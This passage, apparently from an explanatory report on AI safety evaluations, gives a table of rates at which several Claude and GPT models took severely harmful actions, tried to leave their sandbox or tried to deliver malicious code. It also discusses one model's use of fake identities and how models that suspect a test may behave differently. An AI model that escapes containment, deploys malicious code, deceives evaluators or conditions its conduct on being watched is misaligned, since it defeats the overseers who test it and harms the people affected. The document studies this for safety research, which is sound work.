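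| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions in its security exercise and the AI model running the simulation tried to provoke them. In the institute's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, so the problem is not limited to Claude.

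XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why its successors behave better. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the UK incident "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It attributes the improvement in later models mainly to better training. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it does not suspect one.

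The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic's experiment with two versions of Mythos 5 shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, at least in simulations. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors comes from training, and a lower score could partly reflect greater suspicion of tests.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can instead behave worse than it would in the real world, which would lead testers to overestimate the danger. In Anthropic's security exercise, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after calling the environment a simulation. They were right, so they might have held back on the real internet.

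However, a correct belief is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 expressed the same belief when it was wrong. That mistake is more understandable because testers now routinely use AI models to imitate websites, so a model that has read about such tests has some reason to think a realistic website is an imitation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that models showed this apparent awareness in 0.76% of the company's own internal use, where the work was real. Even a low rate matters because real use can far outnumber tests. For example, if a model calls its surroundings simulated in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real sessions, and there are 100 real sessions for every test, then about three-quarters of the sessions in which it says so are real.
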